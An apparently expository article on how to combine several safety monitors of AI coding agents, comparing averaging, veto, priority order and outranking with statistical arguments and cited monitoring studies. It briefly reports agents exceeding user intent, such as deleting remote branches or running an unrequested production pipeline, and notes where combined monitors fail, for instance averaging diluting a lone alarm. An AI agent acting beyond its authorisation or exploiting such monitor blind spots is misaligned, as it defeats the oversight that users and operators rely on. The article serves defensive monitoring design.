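# Combining AI safety monitors by averaging, veto, priority order or outranking

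## What the monitors report and what a combining rule does

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, such as by editing files, running commands, sending messages and sometimes spending money on someone's behalf. A monitor is any program, classifier or second language model that evaluates an agent's action. Companies often run several monitors on the same agent, and their outputs sometimes conflict because the monitors process different material and make different mistakes. A combining rule turns these outputs into one decision to allow the action, hold it for a person to review, or block it.

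Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running a command, and they got into the habit of agreeing. They approved 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default for individual and team subscribers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that Codex requests outside its restricted workspace (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

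### What a monitor reads

Most monitors receive the proposed action and some record of what led up to it. For example, *HARDE* (2026), which is about controlling agents as they run, includes a monitor prompt that contains the user's visible request, the agent's steps so far, and the next tool call, which is the command the agent wants to run and its arguments.

Two monitors that both "read the transcript" may see quite different evidence, because designers disagree about how much of the record to include. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad approval, and strips out the results of earlier commands because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The classifier therefore loses some context. If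 the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* gets a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks of its own.

Other monitors read the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally to produce each word, instead of its text. A probe is a small classifier that does this. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than the language model it monitors. It produces a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the conversation at the first token whose score passes a threshold. The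 researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a sample of harmless conversations. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. A probe also adds little computation, because it reuses what the agent has already computed.

Some monitors check permissions without examining the action's content. Codex works inside a sandbox, a workspace with fixed limits on which files it can write and whether it can use the network. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. A reviewing agent handled the other 720 and denied 7. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists more checks at the same point, just before the tool call. They cover the agent's authority, the origin of the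 instruction, the value of the transaction, whether it can be reversed, whether data leaves the organisation, and the budget.

### What a monitor returns

A monitor's output can be as small as one word, as in the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which outputs only yes or no on whether to block. The *HARDE* monitor returns a decision, a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a short reason. The language models in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) rate severity from 1, for no issue, to 10, for catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation. These scales do not all measure the same thing, since the probability of harm is different from the amount of harm.

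A *risk score* is any output on a scale where higher means more dangerous. A *threshold* is the score at or above which a monitor, or the combined rule, raises an alarm. Apollo Research gives the example of counting every grade of 7 or more as a detection. It points out that users can set the threshold themselves if a monitor gives a graded score, whereas the builder of a yes-or-no monitor has already set it for them.

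A monitor's *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it does not flag. The *detection rate* is one minus the miss rate. Anthropic measured both kinds of error for its full classifier. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, or about 40 needless blocks. The miss rate was 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, or about nine misses. The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because real dangerous actions are rare and hard to collect. Lowering a monitor's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

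A monitor can block an action only if it reports its result before the action runs. Apollo Research had its models grade whole sessions after they ended, which helps a company find its worst failures but not stop them. When a result is unclear, a rule can send the action for review. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for instance, describes a system that reads two probes before each tool call, one for whether the agent needs the tool and one for how risky the call is, and converts the readings into allow, review or block.

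### Three scores for one deletion

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes to delete a directory. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

Three monitors with equal weight, A, B and C, score the risk of the deletion. A gives it 0.9, while B and C each give it 0.1. Four families of rules could turn these scores into a decision.

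A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by its monitor's weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights w and risk scores r, the rule raises an alarm when

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ ≥ t.

If each weight is one third, the sum is the ordinary average. An *any-alarm rule* blocks the action if any monitor reaches its own threshold, so every monitor has a veto. An *ordered rule*, which decision theorists call lexicographic, checks the monitors in a fixed sequence and stops at the first decisive score, which here means 0.8 or more to block and 0.2 or less to approve. *Outranking* comes from the study of decisions with several criteria. It tests a claim, here "this deletion is safe enough to allow", and accepts it if monitors with enough total weight support it and none opposes it too strongly.

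| Rule | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average, threshold 0.5 | (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37 | Allow |
| Any-alarm, threshold 0.8 | A alarms at 0.9 | Block |
| Ordered, A first | A's score is decisive | Block |
| Ordered, B or C first | The first score is decisive | Allow |
| Outranking | Two-thirds support for allowing, one strong objection | Allow, unless the objection is strong enough to defeat the claim |

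The scores are the same in every row. The thresholds matter as well as the rules, because with a threshold of 0.35 the average would block the deletion too.

### Whether a low score can offset a high one

Averaging raises no alarm here because the low scores from B and C offset A's 0.9. With A at 0.9, the scores of B and C would have to add up to at least 0.6 for the average to reach 0.5. Even a score of 1.0 from A would not raise the alarm if B and C stayed at 0.1. Averaging is therefore *compensatory*, meaning that low risk scores from some monitors can offset a high score from another. A rule is *non-compensatory* if at least some alarming scores cannot be offset. The any-alarm rule is the plainest example, since no scores from B and C can offset a 0.9 from A.

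The terms come from decision analysis and are much older than AI agents. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials who compare policy options, describes compensatory methods as those that give each option an overall score, so that strong results on some criteria may make up for weak results on others. It names outranking and lexicographic methods as alternatives. It also mentions that analysts who want to keep the overall score can partly prevent this compensation by setting an absolute minimum on each criterion and rejecting options that fall short before adding up the scores.

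Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, applies the distinction to agents and argues that its meaning changes there. When someone chooses a house, compensation describes a preference, such as when a large garden makes up for a small kitchen. When the criteria are safety conditions, compensation means that meeting one condition allows another to be breached. This objection is fair when each monitor checks a different condition, but weaker when all the monitors estimate the same thing, because a low score from B is then a reason to doubt A.

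*PEJWAK* (2026), a work on methods for combining criteria, observes that compensation also comes in degrees. Under outranking, broad support can override a mild objection, but a sufficiently strong objection defeats the claim however many monitors support it. Under an ordered rule, no later score can offset A's alarm if A comes first. If B comes first and approves, the system never consults A, so A's 0.9 goes unused without being outweighed.

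Deployed products mix the two principles, sometimes inside a single monitor. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough, so strong authorisation offsets high risk. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand.

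### Evidence about one fact, or separate requirements

Whether one monitor's favorable score should offset another's unfavorable score depends on what the monitors are for. They may supply noisy evidence about a single fact, such as whether an action is harmful, or they may check separate requirements, such as authority, privacy and budget, all of which the action has to meet. Writing on agent monitoring often conflates these two situations.

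The hardware that shuts down a nuclear reactor uses a vote to combine readings of the same quantity and a veto to combine different quantities. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a plant with four separate channels, each with its own sensors for the same set of quantities, such as coolant pressure and reactor power. The system shuts the reactor down when any two of the four channels show that the same quantity has reached its limit, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a needless shutdown nor prevent a necessary one. One channel showing low pressure and another showing excess power would not trigger a shutdown. But if two channels show that pressure is out of bounds, the reactor shuts down even when the readings for power, flow and every other quantity are normal.

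Apollo Research's graders provide evidence in this sense, since each one estimates the severity of the same session. Their estimates can differ a good deal. When a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent ran a full production pipeline, the grades ranged from 2 to 7. Averaging treats such differences as error that may partly cancel out, and adding up evidence is provably the best way to use it under some conditions.

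*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a system that combines requirements. It checks each action against three authorities: the agent's permissions and spending limits, the rules its owner has signed, and a contract describing what the action does on the target site and whether anyone can undo it. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the system applies the strictest result. An owner's approval cannot override the permissions, because the two authorities cover different requirements.

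*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a small experiment with two monitors that check separate requirements. An agent handling a computer incident must have approval and a recent backup point before it applies a fix, and it must not send secrets or send anything to an unapproved address. One monitor tracked the order of events but had no access to the text of outgoing reports. The other checked the reports and their destinations but had no information about approvals. Ferrando ran 34 scripted requests, six of them unsafe. Either monitor alone let two of the unsafe requests through. Together they let none through and blocked none of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando wrote the cases to exercise both monitors, so the counts illustrate how the monitors cover different requirements but do not estimate how often either would fail in real use.

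Software can easily lose the distinction between evidence and mandatory checks. Ferrando's system translates every monitor's output into permit, reject, inconclusive or error, then applies a general policy, such as rejecting if any monitor rejects, requiring unanimity or following an order of priority. After the translation, an unreliable classifier's rejection and a failed approval check are both just "reject", unless whoever configures the system marks one of them as mandatory. Zabolotnii uses fixed rules to preserve the distinction. A trained model's verdict counts as evidence and can never authorise a consequential action on its own, while every mandatory check must pass, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

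Real cases can fall on both sides of that line. "The user must have authorised this" is a requirement, but checking whether it is met often takes judgment. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Several monitors could reasonably pool their evidence on whether the user consented, much as four sensors vote on pressure, and the pooled answer could still veto the action.

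If A, B and C are all estimating whether the deletion is harmful, the two scores of 0.1 are a reason to suspect that A is wrong. How strong a reason this is depends on how reliable the monitors are and whether they tend to err together. But if A checks whether the user authorised the deletion, B whether private data would leak, and C whether the action fits the budget, then B and C may both be right even if nobody authorised the deletion. The average of 0.37 then doesn't estimate any single thing.

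## The case for adding the scores

Statisticians worked out decades ago how much two low scores, like those from B and C, should reduce concern about a high score like A's when all three estimate the same thing. The calculation compares how often each monitor gives a particular score to harmful actions with how often it gives that score to harmless ones. Under one assumption about the monitors' errors, the calculation reduces to a sum.

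### The most detection for a given number of false alarms

A combining rule, like a single monitor, has to trade false alarms against misses. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared this to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and the danger to the community, and they left that choice to whoever uses the test. They showed how to fix the rate of one error and find the rule that makes the other as rare as possible.

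For monitors, this means choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 1% of harmless actions, and looking for the rule with the highest detection rate. The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an output is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. Writing x for the outputs of all the monitors together,

L(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless).

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule raises an alarm whenever L(x) is at or above a threshold k, with k set to give the chosen false-alarm rate. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more harmful actions.

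The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Outputs on which both rules raise an alarm count equally for both, so they can be set aside. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, the outputs flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule and those flagged only by the rival are equally probable when the action is harmless. But every output flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule is at least k times as probable when the action is harmful as when it is harmless, and every output flagged only by the rival is less than k times as probable. The likelihood-ratio rule therefore detects at least as many harmful actions as the rival.

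This proof compares the likelihood ratio with any procedure that turns the same outputs into a verdict, including a veto, a fixed order of consultation or outranking. None of them can do better than the likelihood ratio, provided that someone knows the probabilities. That condition is hard to meet, because three monitors that each give a score from 0 to 100 can produce about a million combinations, and nobody has enough examples of harmful actions to count how often each one occurs.

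### How the ratio becomes a sum

The problem shrinks if the monitors err independently given the truth. This means that among harmful actions, one monitor's miss does not make another's miss any more or less likely, and the same goes for false alarms among harmless actions. The monitors may still agree most of the time, because they are responding to the same fact. The probability of three outputs together is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

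log L(x) = log L₁(x₁) + log L₂(x₂) + log L₃(x₃).

Raising an alarm when L(x) reaches k is now the same as raising one when the sum of three numbers reaches log k. It is also much easier to estimate how often one monitor gives each of 101 scores than how often each of a million combinations occurs.

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the rule for detectors that each make their own decision, such as sensors in a surveillance network. A recent survey by Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, sets out the weights. If a monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, its contribution to the sum is

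- log(d / f) if it raises an alarm
- log((1 − d) / (1 − f)) if it stays silent.

A monitor that performs better than chance raises the total when it gives an alarm and lowers it when it stays silent, so one monitor's silence can offset another's alarm. The size of each contribution depends on the monitor's reliability. When the detectors are all equally good, their weights are equal, and Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, note that the best rule reduces to checking whether at least k of the n detectors have raised an alarm. They also report that, with many detectors, requiring just one alarm or requiring all of them is suboptimal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) similarly proves that when language models vote on an answer, a plain majority vote is best if the voters are equally accurate.

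Someone who knows how common harmful actions are, and how bad each kind of error is, can calculate the threshold. Someone who doesn't can set it to give a false-alarm rate they are prepared to accept, as Neyman and Pearson did.

Yes-or-no reports discard information. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 stays silent at both 0.79 and 0.10, although a score of 0.79 is much more worrying. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that the 1986 rule is optimal only for the information left in the yes-or-no decisions, and that combining graded reports usually detects more. Graded scores can be added in the same way once each is converted to its log likelihood ratio. Averaging the raw scores is cruder, and has the lemma's guarantee only if the scores rise in step with those log ratios.

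Language models are unlikely to meet the independence condition exactly, since they share training data, designs and sometimes prompts. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the tendency of pairs of judges to vote alike. If that tendency is equally strong whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted sum, but the weights have to account for it. If its strength depends on the true answer, the rule also needs terms for pairs of votes. A weighted sum can therefore be the best rule even when weights that assume independence are wrong, though three monitors with correlated errors provide less evidence than three independent ones.

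### Three equally good monitors

Suppose three general-purpose monitors each have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent. The false-alarm rate is realistic. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) set an AI monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

An alarm from one of these monitors multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and silence multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21. Multiplying the factors from all three monitors gives the likelihood ratio for each number of alarms.

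| Alarms | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | Odds of harm multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 85.7% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0.71% | 54 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.0125% | 4,096 |

A lone alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 16 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.71, so the action looks slightly safer than it did before any monitor examined it. A harmful action would usually set off at least two of the monitors, so exactly one alarm is more typical of a harmless action that one monitor has misjudged.

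Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. On average, two or more monitors will flag 9 of the harmful actions and 72 of the harmless ones, which gives a reviewer 81 cases to check. Also reviewing the actions flagged by only one monitor would catch about one more harmful action but add 1,352 harmless ones. A company might still want to do this if one missed action could be ruinous, and it could do so by setting k, the threshold on the likelihood ratio, below 0.71.

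Requiring alarms from two of the three monitors gives a detection rate of 89.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, both better than any single monitor achieves. To match a single monitor's false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rule can also flag about a third of the actions that only one monitor flags, chosen at random. It then detects 92.6% of harmful actions, compared with 80% for a single monitor. Random selection would be undesirable in practice, but with graded scores the rule can instead select the actions with the highest total scores.

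In the deletion example, if A's score of 0.9 counts as an alarm and B's and C's scores of 0.1 count as no alarm, the odds of harm fall to 0.71 times their previous value. So it was reasonable to allow the action, as averaging did, as long as B and C could have detected the harm.

Adding the evidence can favour one monitor over the majority. If A were a better monitor, with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, its alarm would multiply the odds of harm by 90. After accounting for the silence of the two weaker monitors, the odds would still be four times as high as before.

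### Sixteen models grading coding agents

In July 2026, Apollo Research published a test of averaging scores from monitors for coding agents. Sixteen language models acting as judges graded 2,904 trajectories, which are records of whole coding sessions, for severity on the scale from 1 to 10. The researchers took real sessions, some their own and some from a public collection called SWE-chat, and used a language model to insert a failure into each. The five kinds of failure were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and a broad group of safety and security problems. Each judge received the full record and a rubric for the relevant kind of failure, but was not told what had been inserted or where. These conditions suit averaging because every judge had the same evidence and answered the same question.

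Apollo compared the grades with a reference grade for each session in two ways. Rank correlation measures how well a judge ranks the sessions by severity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference grade, in points on the ten-point scale. Apollo combined several judges by taking the mean of their grades.

| Judges averaged | Best rank correlation | Lowest mean absolute error |
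|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 (Opus 4.8) | 0.90 (GPT-5.5) |
| Two | 0.91 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 0.85 (the same pair) |
| Three | 0.92 (the pair and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.82 (the pair and Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The best averages beat the best single judges only slightly. The savings may matter more, since averages of two cheap models often beat one expensive model. The cheap pair that Apollo recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs about 4 cents per session, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8 alone and 89 cents for the trio with the best rank correlation.

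Averaging different models also worked better than asking the same model several times. Averaging repeated calls to one model reduces its random variation but not its bias. The models' biases differed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash tending to grade harshly and the Claude models tending to be lenient. Repetition hardly reduced most models' absolute error. The small models gained the most from it, but even for them, a second call to a different model was nearly always better than a second call to the same one.

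The benefit depended on which models Apollo combined. Apollo measured how strongly two judges' errors were correlated, that is, whether they missed the reference grade in the same direction on the same sessions. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. All the best pairs and trios combined models from different companies, as one would expect if averaging works by cancelling errors that the judges do not share.

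These results need to be read with care. Language models also produced the reference grades, using a longer process with several rounds of review, and they were told which failure had been inserted. The researchers refined that process until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but a judge can still score well by sharing the reference models' biases. They also chose the best pairs and trios using the same sessions on which they reported the scores, so the gains in the table are upper limits. The failures were artificial, and only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had the top severity of 10, the grade that matters most for blocking. The study compared averages with single judges, not with a veto, and it did not measure detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.

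Two sessions that Apollo describes in detail give some idea of how that comparison might go. In one, the agent ran a production pipeline without being asked. In the other, it saved a website token in a configuration file, which was a minor lapse because tokens of that type are public by design. These are the grades from the trio with the best rank correlation.

| Session | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average | Reference |
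|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production pipeline | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Public token | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3.7 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 gave both sessions a 7, the highest grade either received. An any-alarm rule with one threshold for all three judges would therefore have to flag both sessions or neither. Averaging the grades with a threshold of 5 would flag the pipeline session and pass the token session. But a threshold of 7 on the average would miss the pipeline session, because all three judges underrated it and an average can't exceed the highest grade. Apollo chose the two sessions to illustrate disagreement between models, so they do not show how often either result occurs.

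### When only one monitor can detect the danger

The main objection to adding scores is that it weakens a warning from the only monitor with access to the evidence. In the worked example, B's silence counted in the action's favour because B would have flagged a harmful action 80% of the time. But if B has no access to the relevant evidence, such as the text of an outgoing message, it stays silent 95% of the time whether the message is harmful or not, and its silence should leave the odds unchanged. If the same is true of C, a lone alarm from A should multiply the odds of harm by 16, whereas adding the scores multiplies them by 0.71, which is too low by a factor of more than 20.

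Plain averaging gets worse as the number of such monitors grows. If A gives a score of 1.0 and every other monitor gives 0.1, the average is 0.40 with three monitors and 0.19 with ten. The same problem arises with radar. Viswanathan and Varshney note that a signal may reach some sensors and not others when their coverage areas only partly overlap.

It takes very little of this to change the verdict. Suppose all three monitors can detect most kinds of harm, but a fraction q of harmful actions are detectable only by A. A lone alarm from A then multiplies the odds by

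0.71 × (1 − q) + 16 × q.

This is more than 1 once q passes about 2%, and at 20% it is 3.8. The lone alarm that was rightly outvoted in the original example would now be good evidence of harm.

Defenders of adding can reply that this is an argument only against equal weights, since weights and thresholds can be fitted to what each monitor can detect. When q is 20%, a lone alarm from A raises the odds of harm, while a lone alarm from B or C still lowers them. If A has a weight of 1, B and C have weights of one half each, and the threshold is 1, the sum reaches the threshold when A raises an alarm or when B and C both do. The weights can also vary with the type of action. In the 1986 formula, a monitor that is equally likely to raise an alarm on harmful and harmless actions gets a weight of zero, so a monitor that can't see outgoing messages would drop out of the sum for messages. Apollo's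 results suggest that such adjustments would be useful even for general-purpose judges, because a single judge's rank correlation varied by up to 0.15 between kinds of failure.

Monitors with different abilities can also be worth combining. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a safeguard against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction that combines a probe with a separately trained classifier. The two appeared to pick up different signals, and together they could be more robust than either alone.

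Fitting the weights requires labelled examples, and weights that assume independence can go wrong even when there are plenty of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested several ways of combining language models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, with 38 judges and 350 pairs of answers, a sum weighted by each judge's reliability was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a simple majority vote. Keeping only the three most accurate judges raised this to 80.3%. The weighted sum was also far too confident. It scored 1.23 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, where lower is better, while the majority vote scored 0.57. This would be expected if the judges shared errors and the sum treated each judge's agreement as new evidence.

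Li then used half of the labelled pairs to correct the combined probabilities, and the full panel overtook the three best judges, scoring 0.016 against 0.019. The reversal held on all four benchmarks, which would be a strong argument for keeping every monitor and correcting the combined probabilities if the corrected scores were not so hard to accept at face value. A score of 0.016 implies that the corrected panel was wrong on at most about 2% of pairs, when the same votes had been wrong on 26% before. Rescaling the combined probability could repair that many errors if the original cut-off was badly misplaced. It could also appear to do so if nearly all the correct answers had the same label, because a constant guess would then have scored well too.

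Fitting is hardest for the rare dangers that prompt the objection. If 2% of harmful actions can be detected only by A, that is enough to change what a lone alarm from A means. But Anthropic had 52 real harmful actions when it measured its classifier's miss rate, and 2% of 52 is about one action.

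## The case for letting any one monitor block

An any-alarm rule does not require estimating how often A alone can detect a danger. One argument for the rule applies when monitors check separate requirements. Another applies when all the monitors supply evidence about harm, as in the case for adding, but each detects a different kind of harm.

### Conditions that must all hold

If A checks authorisation, B checks privacy and C checks budget, the deletion has to pass all three checks to be acceptable.

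Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, considers agents whose actions need proper authority, an affordable cost and valid data, and writes the acceptable actions as an intersection:

F = F(authority) ∩ F(resource) ∩ F(evidence).

Besanson accepts weighted sums for choosing among actions already in F, but not for deciding whether an action belongs in F. Besanson tested 264 combinations of weights and thresholds on every possible set of verdicts from three checks. With the worst combination, the weighted sum allowed the action in 48 of the 98 sets where at least one check had stopped it, while taking the strictest verdict allows it in none of them.

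The argument still works when a check is uncertain. If there is only a 10% chance that the user authorised the deletion, the chance that all three conditions hold is at most 10%, whatever probabilities B and C assign to theirs. Averaging can exceed this limit, giving 63% if B and C each assign their conditions a 90% probability.

Besanson proves that adding a check to a veto never makes it more permissive, and that the order of the checks does not matter, as long as the checks leave the action unchanged. Both properties can fail if a check also corrects the action. For example, if a purchasing agent relies on a corrupted unit price, a data check may correct it. That changes the size and value of the order, which may now exceed the agent's spending authority even though the original order did not. To fix this, Besanson reruns every check on the corrected action.

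Exact checks, such as a spending limit, should rarely block an action that complies with them. Ferrando's two rule-based monitors blocked none of the 28 safe requests. But a monitor that often misjudges whether a user consented will block many legitimate actions if it has a veto.

### Harms that only one monitor can detect

The argument from evidence uses the same likelihood ratio as the case for adding, with a different assumption about what the monitors can detect. Suppose there are three kinds of harmful action and each monitor can detect only one: A detects leaked secrets, B destroyed data and C unauthorised spending. When an action leaks a secret, B and C respond exactly as they would to a harmless action.

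If the monitors err independently within each kind, the probability of their three outputs, given a leaked secret, is

P(x₁ | leak) × P(x₂ | harmless) × P(x₃ | harmless).

The probability of the same outputs for a harmless action is

P(x₁ | harmless) × P(x₂ | harmless) × P(x₃ | harmless).

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the terms for B and C and leaves L₁(x₁), A's own likelihood ratio. The other two kinds of harm leave B's and C's ratios in the same way. If the three kinds make up shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ of all harmful actions, the combined ratio is

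L(x) = w₁L₁(x₁) + w₂L₂(x₂) + w₃L₃(x₃).

When each monitor detects a different kind of harm, the combined likelihood ratio is the average of the monitors' ratios, weighted by how common each kind is, rather than their product. In the earlier example, an alarm has a ratio of 16 and silence has a ratio of 0.21. If the three kinds of harm are equally common, one alarm and two silences give (16 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 3 = 5.5, compared with 0.71 when every monitor could detect every harm.

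| Alarms | Share of harmful actions, one monitor per kind of harm | Odds multiply by, one monitor per kind | Odds multiply by, every monitor detects every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 74% | 5.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8% | 10.7 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 16 | 4,096 |

Most harmful actions now set off exactly one alarm. A rule that requires two alarms out of three would detect only about 8% of harmful actions here, compared with 89.6% in the earlier example. A rule that blocks on any alarm detects 82%.

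Reassurance from B and C has little effect because a likelihood ratio can't fall below zero. Even if both monitors gave a ratio of zero, A's 16 would keep the average at 5.3, whereas a single zero would make the product zero, however high A's ratio was. With three equally common kinds of harm, the average is always between a third of the largest ratio and the largest ratio itself, so checking whether any single ratio is large comes close to the best possible rule. If some kinds of harm are rarer than others, their monitors should need stronger evidence before they block.

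This averages likelihood ratios, which is very different from averaging risk scores. A's ratio might be in the hundreds, but its risk score can't exceed 1, so two other scores of 0.1 can pull the average score down to 0.37.

The same mathematics describes a search for one target among several objects. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg (2019) showed thirty people sets of four tilted ellipses and asked whether one of them was a target. The best decision depends on the average of the four ellipses' likelihood ratios. The participants' sensitivity was 18.1% below the best possible, but a model that averaged the ratios with some error fitted their answers better than ten simpler rules, including one that used only the largest observation.

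Averaging the ratios also limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the monitors' errors are related. A correct likelihood ratio averages 1 across harmless actions, so it can reach 100 on at most 1% of them. A weighted average of such ratios has the same guarantee, but a product needs an assumption such as independence. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) establishes this advantage of averaging for a broader class of measures of evidence. If three monitors always raised their false alarms together, the product would reach 4,096 on 5% of harmless actions, whereas independence would imply about one in 8,000.

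### One strong signal or many weak ones

Statisticians have studied a large-scale version of the choice between a sum and a veto. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two ways to test whether any of p noisy readings contain a signal. One adds up the squares of the readings, and the other uses only the largest reading. If just one reading contains a signal, its strength must be on the order of p^(1/4) for the first test to detect it, but only about √(2 log p) for the second. With 10,000 readings, these are 10 and 4.3 times the typical size of the noise.

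The sum does better when the signal is spread across many readings. In this setting, with p readings, the sum is essentially optimal once about √p of them contain a signal, or 100 out of 10,000. The largest reading is optimal when no more than about p^(1/4) of them do, or 10 out of 10,000. Between those two points, a test that counts how many readings exceed each of many levels beats both. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) shows that the largest reading is optimal in nearly all cases with fewer than √p signals if the signals vary enough in strength.

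These results support a veto for large collections of narrow detectors, but they provide little evidence about three monitors. With p = 3 the two formulas give 1.3 and 1.5, and both are approximations that hold only for large p.

### How false alarms accumulate

An any-alarm rule inherits every monitor's false alarms. If k monitors err independently and each has a false-alarm rate a, all of them stay silent on a harmless action with probability (1 − a)^k. The combined false-alarm rate is therefore

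1 − (1 − a)^k.

Ten independent monitors, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, give a combined rate of 9.6%, and the three monitors at 5% in the example give 14.3%. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that without independence, the combined rate can be anywhere between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. For the ten monitors, that means between 1%, if they all misjudge the same actions, and 10%, if no two ever do, so independence is close to the worst case for false alarms.

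False alarms also accumulate over a session. If three monitors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, all check 100 harmless actions and their errors are all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) analyses harm spread across several steps, each of which may look almost normal. When each step provides little evidence, an any-alarm rule can detect more attacks mainly by accepting more false alarms. A monitor that judges the steps together does not have this limit.

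A veto has the same effect when researchers use it to measure harm. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of models that handle both text and images, and counted a response as harmful if either of two language models judged it so. The resulting rate can't be lower than the rate from either judge alone, and it includes every response that either judge wrongly flagged.

A company can limit the combined false-alarm rate by raising each monitor's threshold. The Bonferroni correction keeps the combined rate at or below a budget b by limiting each of the k monitors to a rate of b / k, however their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the Šidák correction allows each monitor a slightly higher rate of 1 − (1 − b)^(1/k). With ten monitors and a budget of 1%, Bonferroni allows each monitor 0.1% and Šidák allows 0.1005%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

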